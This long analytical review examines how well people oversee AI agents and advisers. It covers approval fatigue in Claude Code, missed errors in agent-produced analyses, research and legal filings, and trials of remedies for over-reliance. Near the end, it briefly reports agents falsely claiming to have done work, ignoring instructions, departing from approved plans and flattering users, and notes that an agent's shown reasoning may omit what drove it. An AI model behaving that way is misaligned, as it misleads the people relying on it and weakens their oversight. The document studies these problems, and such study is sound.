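Early in a session, testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5 per cent, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Psychologists call this kind of decline habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that recurs without consequence. Operators likewise learn to ignore an alarm that is nearly always false. After approving 50 harmless commands, a person has good evidence that the next one will be harmless too, and starts clicking "yes" without judging each command.

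The decline may look steeper than it is. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who met it late may have been hastier from the start.

Habituation during the session also explains only part of the failure, because the testers already missed 83 per cent of the commands near the start. Some may already have had the habit of approving prompts, since people who use Claude Code in ordinary work approve nearly all of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver as well as habit, and that they do not necessarily show growing trust.

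Another possibility is that people can't tell from the prompt what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. In 31 of them, a contributing factor was a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script can look routine because it doesn't show what the script does. Even someone who reads such a prompt carefully lacks the information needed to decide whether to refuse it.

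*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people do much better when prompts are readable and problems are common. In the experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the assistant's tasks required, and participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6 per cent of the time. They also treated the seven differently, as 30 of 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport but only 7 allowed a public post that the user was travelling.

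Yan's results do not show that fewer prompts make people more careful. In another group, a model allowed eight of the actions automatically and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the actions that went too far, slightly less than participants who answered all 18 prompts. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few for habituation to matter, or perhaps people assumed that a model had already vetted what reached them. The experiment differs from Anthropic's in wording, length and the share of bad actions, so it is unclear which difference produced the higher rate. Participants also saw at most 18 prompts, over about 11 minutes on average, whereas an agent at work may ask for permission hundreds of times.

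### Work without a test suite

Most professional work has no equivalent of a software test. This could make checking harder, because nothing automatically flags errors, or it could make people more careful, because they have no passing result to reassure them. The experiments so far favour the first possibility, mainly because people treat other signs as if they were a passed test.

In data analysis, the sign may be an accuracy score. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees leave their jobs. The participants used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running as an agent. They were told that the data did not record who had left, so they or the agent had to create a substitute for that information. Without guidance, the agent tended to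 build the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions.

If the agent labels everyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as a likely leaver, a model trained on hours and meetings will reproduce that label almost perfectly without learning anything about who actually leaves. The result looks like a finished analysis with an accuracy above 90 per cent. Eleven of the 15 participants who trained a model handed in one with this flaw. Two of the eight people with more data-science expertise realised that their model was circular, and none of the twelve novices did.

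Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with such work were more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better. The seven people who could best explain their own analysis completed an average of 30 per cent of what the task required, compared with 76 per cent for the rest. A manager who saw only the finished notebooks would probably have preferred those from the people who understood their analysis least. The sample is small and comes from a single company, and job applicants had been given days for the same task.

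When an agent does research on the web, a sensible-looking method can mislead people just as a high score can. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, although the task was simple enough for anyone to check.

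In a second study, 12 people judged answers that the agent had already produced. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. Reasonable steps are weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can take the right steps on the right website and still copy the wrong price.

The researchers then built a display that listed the requirements, ticked those the agent appeared to have met, and stated the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people used both this and the ordinary display. Their overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging from the published averages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with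 the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one, perhaps because the ticks reassured them as a passing test would.

Long documents are even harder to check. In an experiment reported in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), four reviewers had an hour to find errors that the researchers had planted in a scientific paper written by an agent. They could also consult the agent's code. They reported 21 problems between them, and only one matched a planted error. Four other reviewers, who could question a second agent with access to the full research record, found an average of 3.5 planted errors each. These numbers are only a rough indication, because each group had four people and the developers were testing their own system. Some of the other 20 problems the first group reported may also have been real, since a paper can have faults that nobody planted.

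Reviewers also miss many planted errors in people's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes three trials of ordinary peer review. In one, 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses. In another, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 per cent missed that the results did not support the conclusions. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from reviewing a finished document, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Agents make the problem worse by producing many more documents to review.

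The evidence on legal research is a record of failures, not an experiment. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year. Nobody knows how many fabrications lawyers caught before filing, so the failure rate can't be calculated from this count. The filings do show that some people skip even an easy check, since a lawyer can usually find out in minutes whether a case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder, because the lawyer has to read the case. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote some filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

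People who want to check an agent's work may still miss its mistakes. *CoworkerBench* (2026) had people work through simulated office days, many of them with an AI assistant. The assistant did most or all of the work on 96 of 173 such days. Of the 55 people who answered the exit survey, only 2 would have trusted an AI to do such a day's work unchecked, and 18 had caught the assistant making a mistake. The survey can't measure how many mistakes the others overlooked.

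The clearest success comes from medicine. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. One likely reason is that a doctor who was in the room can compare the draft with her memory of what the patient said. *For the record* adds that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. *From authoring to editing* is more doubtful about these systems in everyday use, arguing that studies have measured the time doctors save, but not whether they review the notes or how well they do it.

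## Trials of ways to correct reliance

A remedy can change how much advice people accept without helping them tell right advice from wrong. It helps them do so if it widens the gap between the share of right advice they accept and the share of wrong advice they accept. The gap is zero for someone who accepts advice at random and 100 percentage points for someone who accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong.

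The remedies below are attempts to improve the decisions people make when they can see an AI's advice. They differ from automated checks on an agent's commands, which spare people some decisions, and from advisers that withhold some of their advice, which leave people to decide some cases alone.

### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

The team that gave Pakistani doctors flawed recommendations has since tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations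 (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Flawed recommendations had lowered doctors' scores by 14.0 points in the team's earlier trial, so the cues may offset about half of such a loss. The comparison is rough, because the trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If the doctors improved only on the three with errors, they gained an average of about 15 points on those. But the lights may also have encouraged them to accept more of the good recommendations. Unlike the lights, ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is the same for every case, so doctors can't use it to tell which recommendations are likely to be wrong, though it might make them check more carefully. Doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

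Under the trial's registered plan, three models rate their confidence in each recommendation, and the average rating determines the light's colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100 per cent, and green only if all three ratings are 100 per cent. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90 per cent and the models rate a wrong recommendation at 98, 97 and 60. The average is 85, so the light is red. If the lowest rating had been 80 instead, the average would have been about 92 and the light would have been orange.

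One of the three raters is GPT-5.1 itself (the others are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). This probably mattered little in the trial because the researchers inserted the errors, and a model that would have diagnosed the patient correctly has a good chance of detecting an altered recommendation. In a hospital, the errors would be GPT-5.1's own, and it may be as confident when rating them as when writing them. The other two models may share some of its mistakes. The light is therefore likely to be wrong more often in practice than in the trial.

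In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The advice was right half of the time. When the labels were high for right advice and low for wrong advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When the researchers reversed the labels, it rose by only 2 points.

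The reversed labels made people more likely to accept wrong advice, but they increased rejection of right advice even more. Fregosi and colleagues score under-reliance on a scale where 1 means that people who started with a wrong answer refused right advice as often as they took it. The score was 0.54 when right advice came with high confidence and 6.29 when it came with low confidence. A red light on a good recommendation could do a lot of harm, and a hospital that investigated only cases where doctors accepted wrong advice would miss that harm. Doctors may be harder to mislead than these participants, who in a pilot solved only about a quarter of such puzzles unaided and so had little but the label to guide them.

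A light that rates only the AI also omits how likely the doctor is to be right. If the AI's recommendation has a 70 per cent chance of being right, a doctor should accept it when their own diagnosis has a 50 per cent chance, but not when it has a 90 per cent chance. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested displays and procedures based on estimates of how likely both the person and the AI were to be right in each case. These displays and procedures reduced over-reliance without causing under-reliance.

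### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people see advice first, they may never form an opinion of their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think at the moment of decision, which they call cognitive forcing. People either answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

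When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice and explanation straight away agreed with it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people in the forcing groups. Forcing did not make people as accurate as those without AI, who found the right ingredient on 49 per cent of these questions, compared with 27 per cent for the forcing groups and 8 per cent for people who saw the advice straight away. For the whole decision, including the replacement, the drop in over-reliance was small enough to be due to chance.

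Overall, people chose the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57 per cent of the time) as without it (56). Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, these figures imply that people in the forcing groups did about five points worse when the advice was right, at roughly 67 per cent instead of 72. The gap between accepting right and wrong advice grew from about 8 points to about 19, so forcing seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong. Overall accuracy hardly rose because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so the small loss when the advice was right offset most of the large gain when it was wrong.

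These results are averaged over all three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs, so the experiment provides little evidence about the specific effect of deciding first.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found that having people make their own prediction before seeing the AI's increased over-reliance. They recruited 300 people online to play staff in a student support office and predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, while others predicted first and then saw it. The AI was wrong about four of the students. Among the 298 people who finished, those who predicted first had about 1.6 times the odds of agreeing with a wrong AI prediction (p = 0.001). The paper's abstract states this result more mildly, as "no evidence" that deciding first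 reduces over-reliance.

Agreement across all 15 students rose much less, and that rise could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Deciding first therefore seems to have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. It also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes per session compared with 13.8.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict, though nobody has tested them. Each student had only two possible outcomes, so anyone whose first prediction was wrong would see a wrong AI agree with them, which could look like independent confirmation. With about ten ingredients to choose from, a wrong AI would match a wrong first answer less often, and the first answer would more often give people a reason to doubt the advice. The ingredient the AI missed was also visible on the plate, whereas its mistakes about students were chosen at random and may have left no clue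 in the records. Finally, everyone in the student experiment saw the same four wrong predictions, so a few unusual students could have strongly influenced the result.

Participants' stated trust only weakly predicted how much they relied on the AI. Trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both how often they agreed with the AI and how often they switched to its answer, so it accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in each. People who said they knew more about the subject reported more trust in the AI, but they relied on it no differently.

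Trials with professionals have also had mixed results. Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared deciding first with consulting the AI from the start, using 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4. Doctors who could consult it from the start scored 85 per cent and those who decided first scored 82, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who could consult it from the start scored 8.9 points higher. But GPT-4 alone scored close to 90 per cent, compared with 75 for doctors without it, so anything that made doctors rely on it more would probably have raised their scores. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial is weak evidence about over-reliance.

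The doctors who answered before consulting GPT-4 pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the researchers found signs that the answers influenced it anyway. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should leave her own answer out of the first message.

Giving a first answer can also make people harder to persuade. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. This held after the researchers allowed for whether the person and the AI were right. Reading other evidence first may have a similar effect. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced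 people most when they came before the reviews, and people who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion. Keeping their opinion would help if the summary was wrong, but not if it contained something they had missed.

### Questions about an agent's plan

Deciding first is rarely practical when an agent does the work, because the person would have to do the task themselves, but they can examine the agent's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw an AI's plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans had a fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

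Before giving feedback on the draft, participants answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed, "what if" questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, both sets, or neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to participants' mental load, and combining the two sets did not help further. However, participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two sets by asking its staff would probably pick the less effective one.

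The unequal group sizes are a reason for some caution. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in turn, but 60 people finished in the group without questions and only 45 in the group with questions about assumptions. If the least patient people quit when they saw the extra questions, those who remained would have caught more errors even if the questions had no effect.

Questions about a plan also can't catch every kind of error. If an agent plans to "take the growth rate from the market data", a question about assumptions might prompt the London analyst to ask how recent the data are. But if the agent plans to use the latest figures and then copies an old one, the memo will be wrong even though the plan is sound. In this experiment the draft always followed the plan, so every error was visible in both.

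### Explanations

An explanation should let people reject advice that rests on bad reasoning, but only if they evaluate the reasoning each time, which takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. If so, explanations will make people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. People who review an agent's work can respond to evidence in the same way. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, four of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing out that the agent had supplied evidence.

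*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested written explanations and separate verdicts for each kind of evidence as ways to make AI advice more transparent. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75 per cent of the time. One group saw its overall verdict. The other also saw one verdict based on the car's photographs and another based on its listed attributes, such as mileage and registration year. Half of each group also got written explanations.

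Explanations made people follow right advice more often (74.6 per cent of the time, against 69.9) but had no detectable effect on how often they overrode wrong advice. Splitting the advice by source also led people to follow right advice more often (74.7 per cent, against 69.8), but they overrode wrong advice less often (35.8 per cent, against 41.9). People who got both features accepted right advice 12.8 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 11.6 points for people who got neither. The two groups were therefore almost equally good at telling right advice from wrong, and accuracy rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent mainly because people followed the AI more. They would have scored 75 per cent if they had always followed it.

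The split display had almost no effect on people's behaviour unless the photographs and attributes led to the same verdict. When they did, the display raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but also cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right equally often whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more.

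Participants were not necessarily foolish to trust the agreement between the two verdicts, because nobody had told them it was uninformative, and in ordinary life agreement is often a good sign. But both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. An analyst could be misled in the same way if an agent took a growth rate from an old table and used it in two sections of a memo.

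Professional experience may offer some protection against wrong AI advice, but less when the AI gives its reasoning in writing. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66.0 per cent of the time and the online recruits 75.5 per cent. When the wrong answer came with written reasoning alone, the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

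Some explanations do reduce over-reliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations helped only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. An explanation is therefore useful if it makes a check take less effort or catch a larger share of errors. For example, if an AI supports its reading of a lease with a paragraph on why landlords dislike changes of ownership, the reading sounds plausible, but the analyst still has to find the clause. A page number would take her straight to it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* also describes a study in which people given sources were more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, whereas explanations increased trust in both. Sources can have this effect only if people open them or notice that they are missing.

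### Stated uncertainty

A system can also warn people through the wording of its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent with "I am certain it's". The rate was 68 per cent with the neutral "I would answer it's", so adding "pretty sure" seems to have reduced reliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording.

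Wording clearly changes how much people rely on an answer. Whether it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones depends on whether the system hedges more when it is wrong, as with the confidence labels on the logic puzzles. Showing people a confidence number may not help much. In the meal experiment, the group that saw a message stating the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did not differ significantly from the group that saw only explanations.

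Even well-placed hedges can cause a lot of under-reliance. Suppose an AI adviser reads 80 of 100 leases correctly, and hedges on 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 16 of its 80 right ones. Without hedges, an analyst accepts 90 per cent of its answers. With them, she still accepts 90 per cent of the unhedged answers but only 40 per cent of the hedged ones.

| | Without hedges | With hedges |
|---|---|---|
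| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The gap between the two acceptance rates grows from 0 to 20 points, a real improvement in her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But she rejects eight right answers in the course of avoiding six wrong ones, because right answers are so much more common. Opening the lease when she sees a hedge takes her some time, but if she goes with her own guess instead, she may make more errors than before.

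### Feedback on outcomes

People can't learn when to believe an adviser if they never find out whether it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 studies in the original meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 decisions and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 had conditions in which participants found out the correct answers.

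The results below are in standard deviations, and negative numbers again mean that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

| | Without feedback | With feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

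The differences come from a separate estimate, so they don't exactly match the other columns. Feedback made no clear difference where the AI gave no explanations. Feedback may teach people which kinds of explanation tend to accompany wrong answers, so they stop taking every explanation as reassurance.

Combining feedback with explanations is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Only 24 of the results come from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and the interval for their average includes zero.

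It is also unclear whether feedback helps people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In three studies that published individual decisions, people gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided that the task gave them useful cues. But people can do that just by following the AI more often, without getting better at judging when it is right. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment gives more direct evidence that this judgment improved, though it tested feedback only together with payment.

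Feedback also requires someone to establish the right answer, which takes no effort for a puzzle but may take a lawyer an hour for a lease.

### Training

Most of the evidence on training shows its limits. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed recommendations misled doctors who had received 20 hours of training. The traffic-light trial required at least 10 hours of training, but doctors who did not see the cues scored 7.6 points lower than those who did, so training had left room for improvement.

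Neither trial had an untrained group, so it is unknown whether the training helped. The prompting overview in the Boston Consulting Group experiment did not visibly help. It was brief and taught people more about getting answers from GPT-4 than about doubting them.

Higher questionnaire scores after training don't show that people make better decisions. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model being trained, and afterwards reported higher AI literacy than 133 people in a comparison group (55.2 points against 51.4). Trust in AI fell in both groups, perhaps because both sets of materials discussed AI's limitations. The study was about resisting persuasion, so it doesn't show whether the training helped people reject wrong advice or made them doubt correct advice.

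Reminders at the moment of decision may work better than lessons beforehand. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which measures such as checklists and deliberate pauses improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about errors in reasoning.

### The remedies compared

The effects below come from different tasks and scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Error targeted | Size of effect | Cost in time | Quality of evidence |
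|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy and traffic light | Over-reliance | Diagnostic score up 7.6 points (1.4 to 13.9) | Probably seconds per case | One randomised trial with 72 doctors and planted errors |
| Confidence labels | Both | Accuracy up 20 points with matching labels, 2 with reversed ones | Probably seconds per answer | One experiment by Fregosi and colleagues with puzzles and a simulated AI |
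| Deciding first | Over-reliance | Agreement with wrong advice down from 64 to 48 per cent across three forcing designs; odds 1.6 times higher in a direct test | 2.6 minutes more over 15 decisions | Randomised experiments that conflict |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Over-reliance | Lower over-reliance than with no questions | A few questions per task | One experiment by Ghosh and colleagues with uneven group sizes |
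| Written explanations | Both | Right advice followed 4.7 points more often; no detectable change in overriding wrong advice | Reading time | Randomised experiment with 240 people; earlier studies also found little gain in discrimination |
| Advice split by source | Both | Right advice followed 4.9 points more often; wrong advice overridden 6.1 points less often | Reading time | Same experiment; agreement was uninformative by design |
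| Outcome feedback with explanations | Both | 0.60 standard deviations (0 to 0.94) | Someone must establish the right answer | Comparison across studies by Berger and colleagues; none varied feedback |
| Training | Over-reliance | Unknown for wrong advice | 10 to 20 hours in the trials with doctors | No untrained comparison group in those trials |

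## What usage records and surveys show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of the actions it asks permission to take. In a 2025 survey of British and American knowledge workers, 62 per cent called AI agents unreliable. The two figures describe different people making different judgements, so they conflict less than they seem to. Neither measures over-reliance or under-reliance on agents, because nobody established which of the agents' work was right.

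### Approvals and interruptions

Instead of approving each action, users of Claude Code can turn on full automatic approval and interrupt the agent when they want to stop or redirect it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares these habits among newer and more experienced users. Those with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 used it in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5 per cent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

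The rate at which users interrupt the agent nearly doubles with experience, but only to about 9 per cent of turns. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each step. The Decoder, a technology news site, plays down the increase, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Many interruptions are not corrections. In a sample of 500,000, people stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or correct it in 32 per cent of cases. In another 17 per cent, they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others wanted to do the next step themselves or already had the help they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they stop the agent to supply context or correct it in about 3 per cent of turns.

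Interruptions would probably increase somewhat even if people objected to the agent's actions no more often than before, because users who turn off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users start with manual approval because it is the default.

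The users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five or more a day. These users may have been keener on automatic approval from the start, and people who had bad experiences may have left. The trend could partly reflect who kept using the product rather than changes in people's habits.

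Anthropic also examined agents that other companies build on its models. It found signs of some human involvement in 87 per cent of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. One likely reason for the difference is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. The percentages are rough because a Claude model classified the actions and sometimes detected a human where there was none. Anthropic also can't see whether anyone at the other companies reviews the finished work.

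### Why approving 97 per cent does not prove over-reliance

Anthropic published the 97 per cent figure in an August 2026 article on auto mode, the automated check that replaces most permission prompts. It argued that such a high rate suggests many people approve reflexively, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". But Anthropic also acknowledged in the August article that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful person would approve too.

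Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and ten of those actions would be harmful. Someone who judged every request perfectly would approve 99 per cent of them, more than actual users do. A user who approves 97 per cent rejects 30 requests, which could include all ten harmful actions or none of them.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
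| Judges every request correctly | 99% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 |
| Refuses 30, including all the harmful ones | 97% | 0 of 10 | 20 of 990 |
| Refuses 30, all of them harmless | 97% | 10 of 10 | 30 of 990 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 |

Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were harmful. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of careless approval because the researchers had planted the dangerous commands, and most testers approved them.

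The 97 per cent figure also leaves out the most permissive users, because people who have turned off permission prompts have nothing to approve. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

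Turning off prompts can be reasonable, though, if the agent works in an isolated copy of a project, where its mistakes can do little damage and the user can discard them. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2 per cent of software practitioners were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

Claude Code users approve almost every command, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. A plan usually arrives before the work begins and describes the whole approach, so it is relatively easy to judge and change. Refusing a command halfway through a job interrupts the work, and the command may be hard to understand by itself.

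The plan figure shows that users don't simply agree to whatever the agent proposes, but it can't show that the plans they reject are bad. A user who rejects a sound plan and gets an equally good one has wasted time, which is under-reliance. Another may reject a sound plan because it made her realise she wanted something else, which is a normal part of working out a task.

### What people say about their own checking

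*Let the Agent Do It?*, a study from universities in Sweden, Australia and the Netherlands, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. The second figure is probably too low, since people may not notice their attention slipping or may not want to admit it. Participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents may be over-represented.

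In the same survey, 42.1 per cent said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of the agent's reasoning, its running account of what it is doing and why, because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. They may still check the work itself: 73.9 per cent of all 115 respondents said they manually review the agent's changes. Someone who skips the reasoning but reads the code may be using limited time well, particularly as the displayed reasoning may leave out some of what led the agent to act.

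Among respondents, 76.6 per cent also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 70.1 per cent said they oversee the agent more closely when the task is important or risky. Checking more when more is at stake is sensible, but deadlines make it harder. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something decided "I'm not going to read anything", and would test the result and ship it if it worked. Defects that do not show up in testing can get through this way.

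Self-reports like these depend on what people noticed and remember. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, tested how well people recall an agent's failures. The researchers first used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work. They sorted 6,623 failures into 23 categories, such as ignoring an instruction, falsely claiming to have done something, or running on without making progress. In 11.5 per cent of the failures, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, so even careful review of a plan offers limited protection.

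They then recruited 73 experienced users and asked each to recall a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 described a specific failure of this kind, and the answers together covered 14 of the 23 categories. When participants read concrete scenarios, at least one person reported experiencing each category. For example, 13 of 16 had seen an agent flatter them or apologise too much, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often people recalled a type of failure had no detectable relationship with how many had experienced it.

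When people answer an open question about whether agents are reliable, they probably rely on a few memorable failures, and they can't account for failures that nobody noticed. The participants rated the most serious categories of failure as the hardest to notice, so general opinions may give too little weight to the failures that matter most. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and nearly half of the participants were software engineers.

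In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked about particular tasks, which avoided some of the vagueness of general questions. Their 319 respondents, recruited through the online platform Prolific, gave 936 examples of using AI at work. All used AI tools at least once a week, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI for a task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability. They also described time pressure as a barrier to critical thinking.

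This doesn't show that confidence in AI makes people careless. They may have been more confident on tasks that the AI does well, where checking less is reasonable. Less critical thinking is also not the same as over-reliance, since the accepted answer may be right. Lee and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, similarly note that a person who uses AI text without editing it may have read it critically and decided that it needed no changes. Records of edits would miss that decision, so it helps to ask people about their thinking as well as watch what they do.

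### What Asana's survey measured

In an August 2025 survey of 2,025 knowledge workers, 62 per cent called agents unreliable. Asana, which sells work-management software, commissioned the survey, and 1,021 of the respondents were in the UK, according to Computing's *UK workers say AI agents are 'unreliable'*. HR Dive reports that 54 per cent expected agents to create extra work because teams would have to correct or redo their output. If much of that output was right, redoing it would be under-reliance, but the survey results don't separate necessary corrections from unnecessary ones.

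Asana had a commercial interest in the results. On the day they came out, Asana (2025) announced its own AI agents and argued that other agents lacked the context, checkpoints and controls to work well in a team. A finding that workers want agents but don't trust the existing ones helps sell such a product. The choice and wording of the questions may have influenced the numbers, though Asana's interest doesn't make them false.

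It isn't clear that respondents were delegating much work. Journalists have described the survey's other well-known figure, 27 per cent, in three ways. HR Dive reports it as the share of their work that workers say they would delegate to agents today. Carey (2025), in *Why workers still hesitate to embrace their AI colleagues*, describes it as the share they feel ready to delegate, while The AI Economy's *Workers Hesitant to Trust AI Agents with Their Work* reports it as the share they already delegate. Only the last describes behaviour. If either of the others is right, the survey compares one attitude with another.

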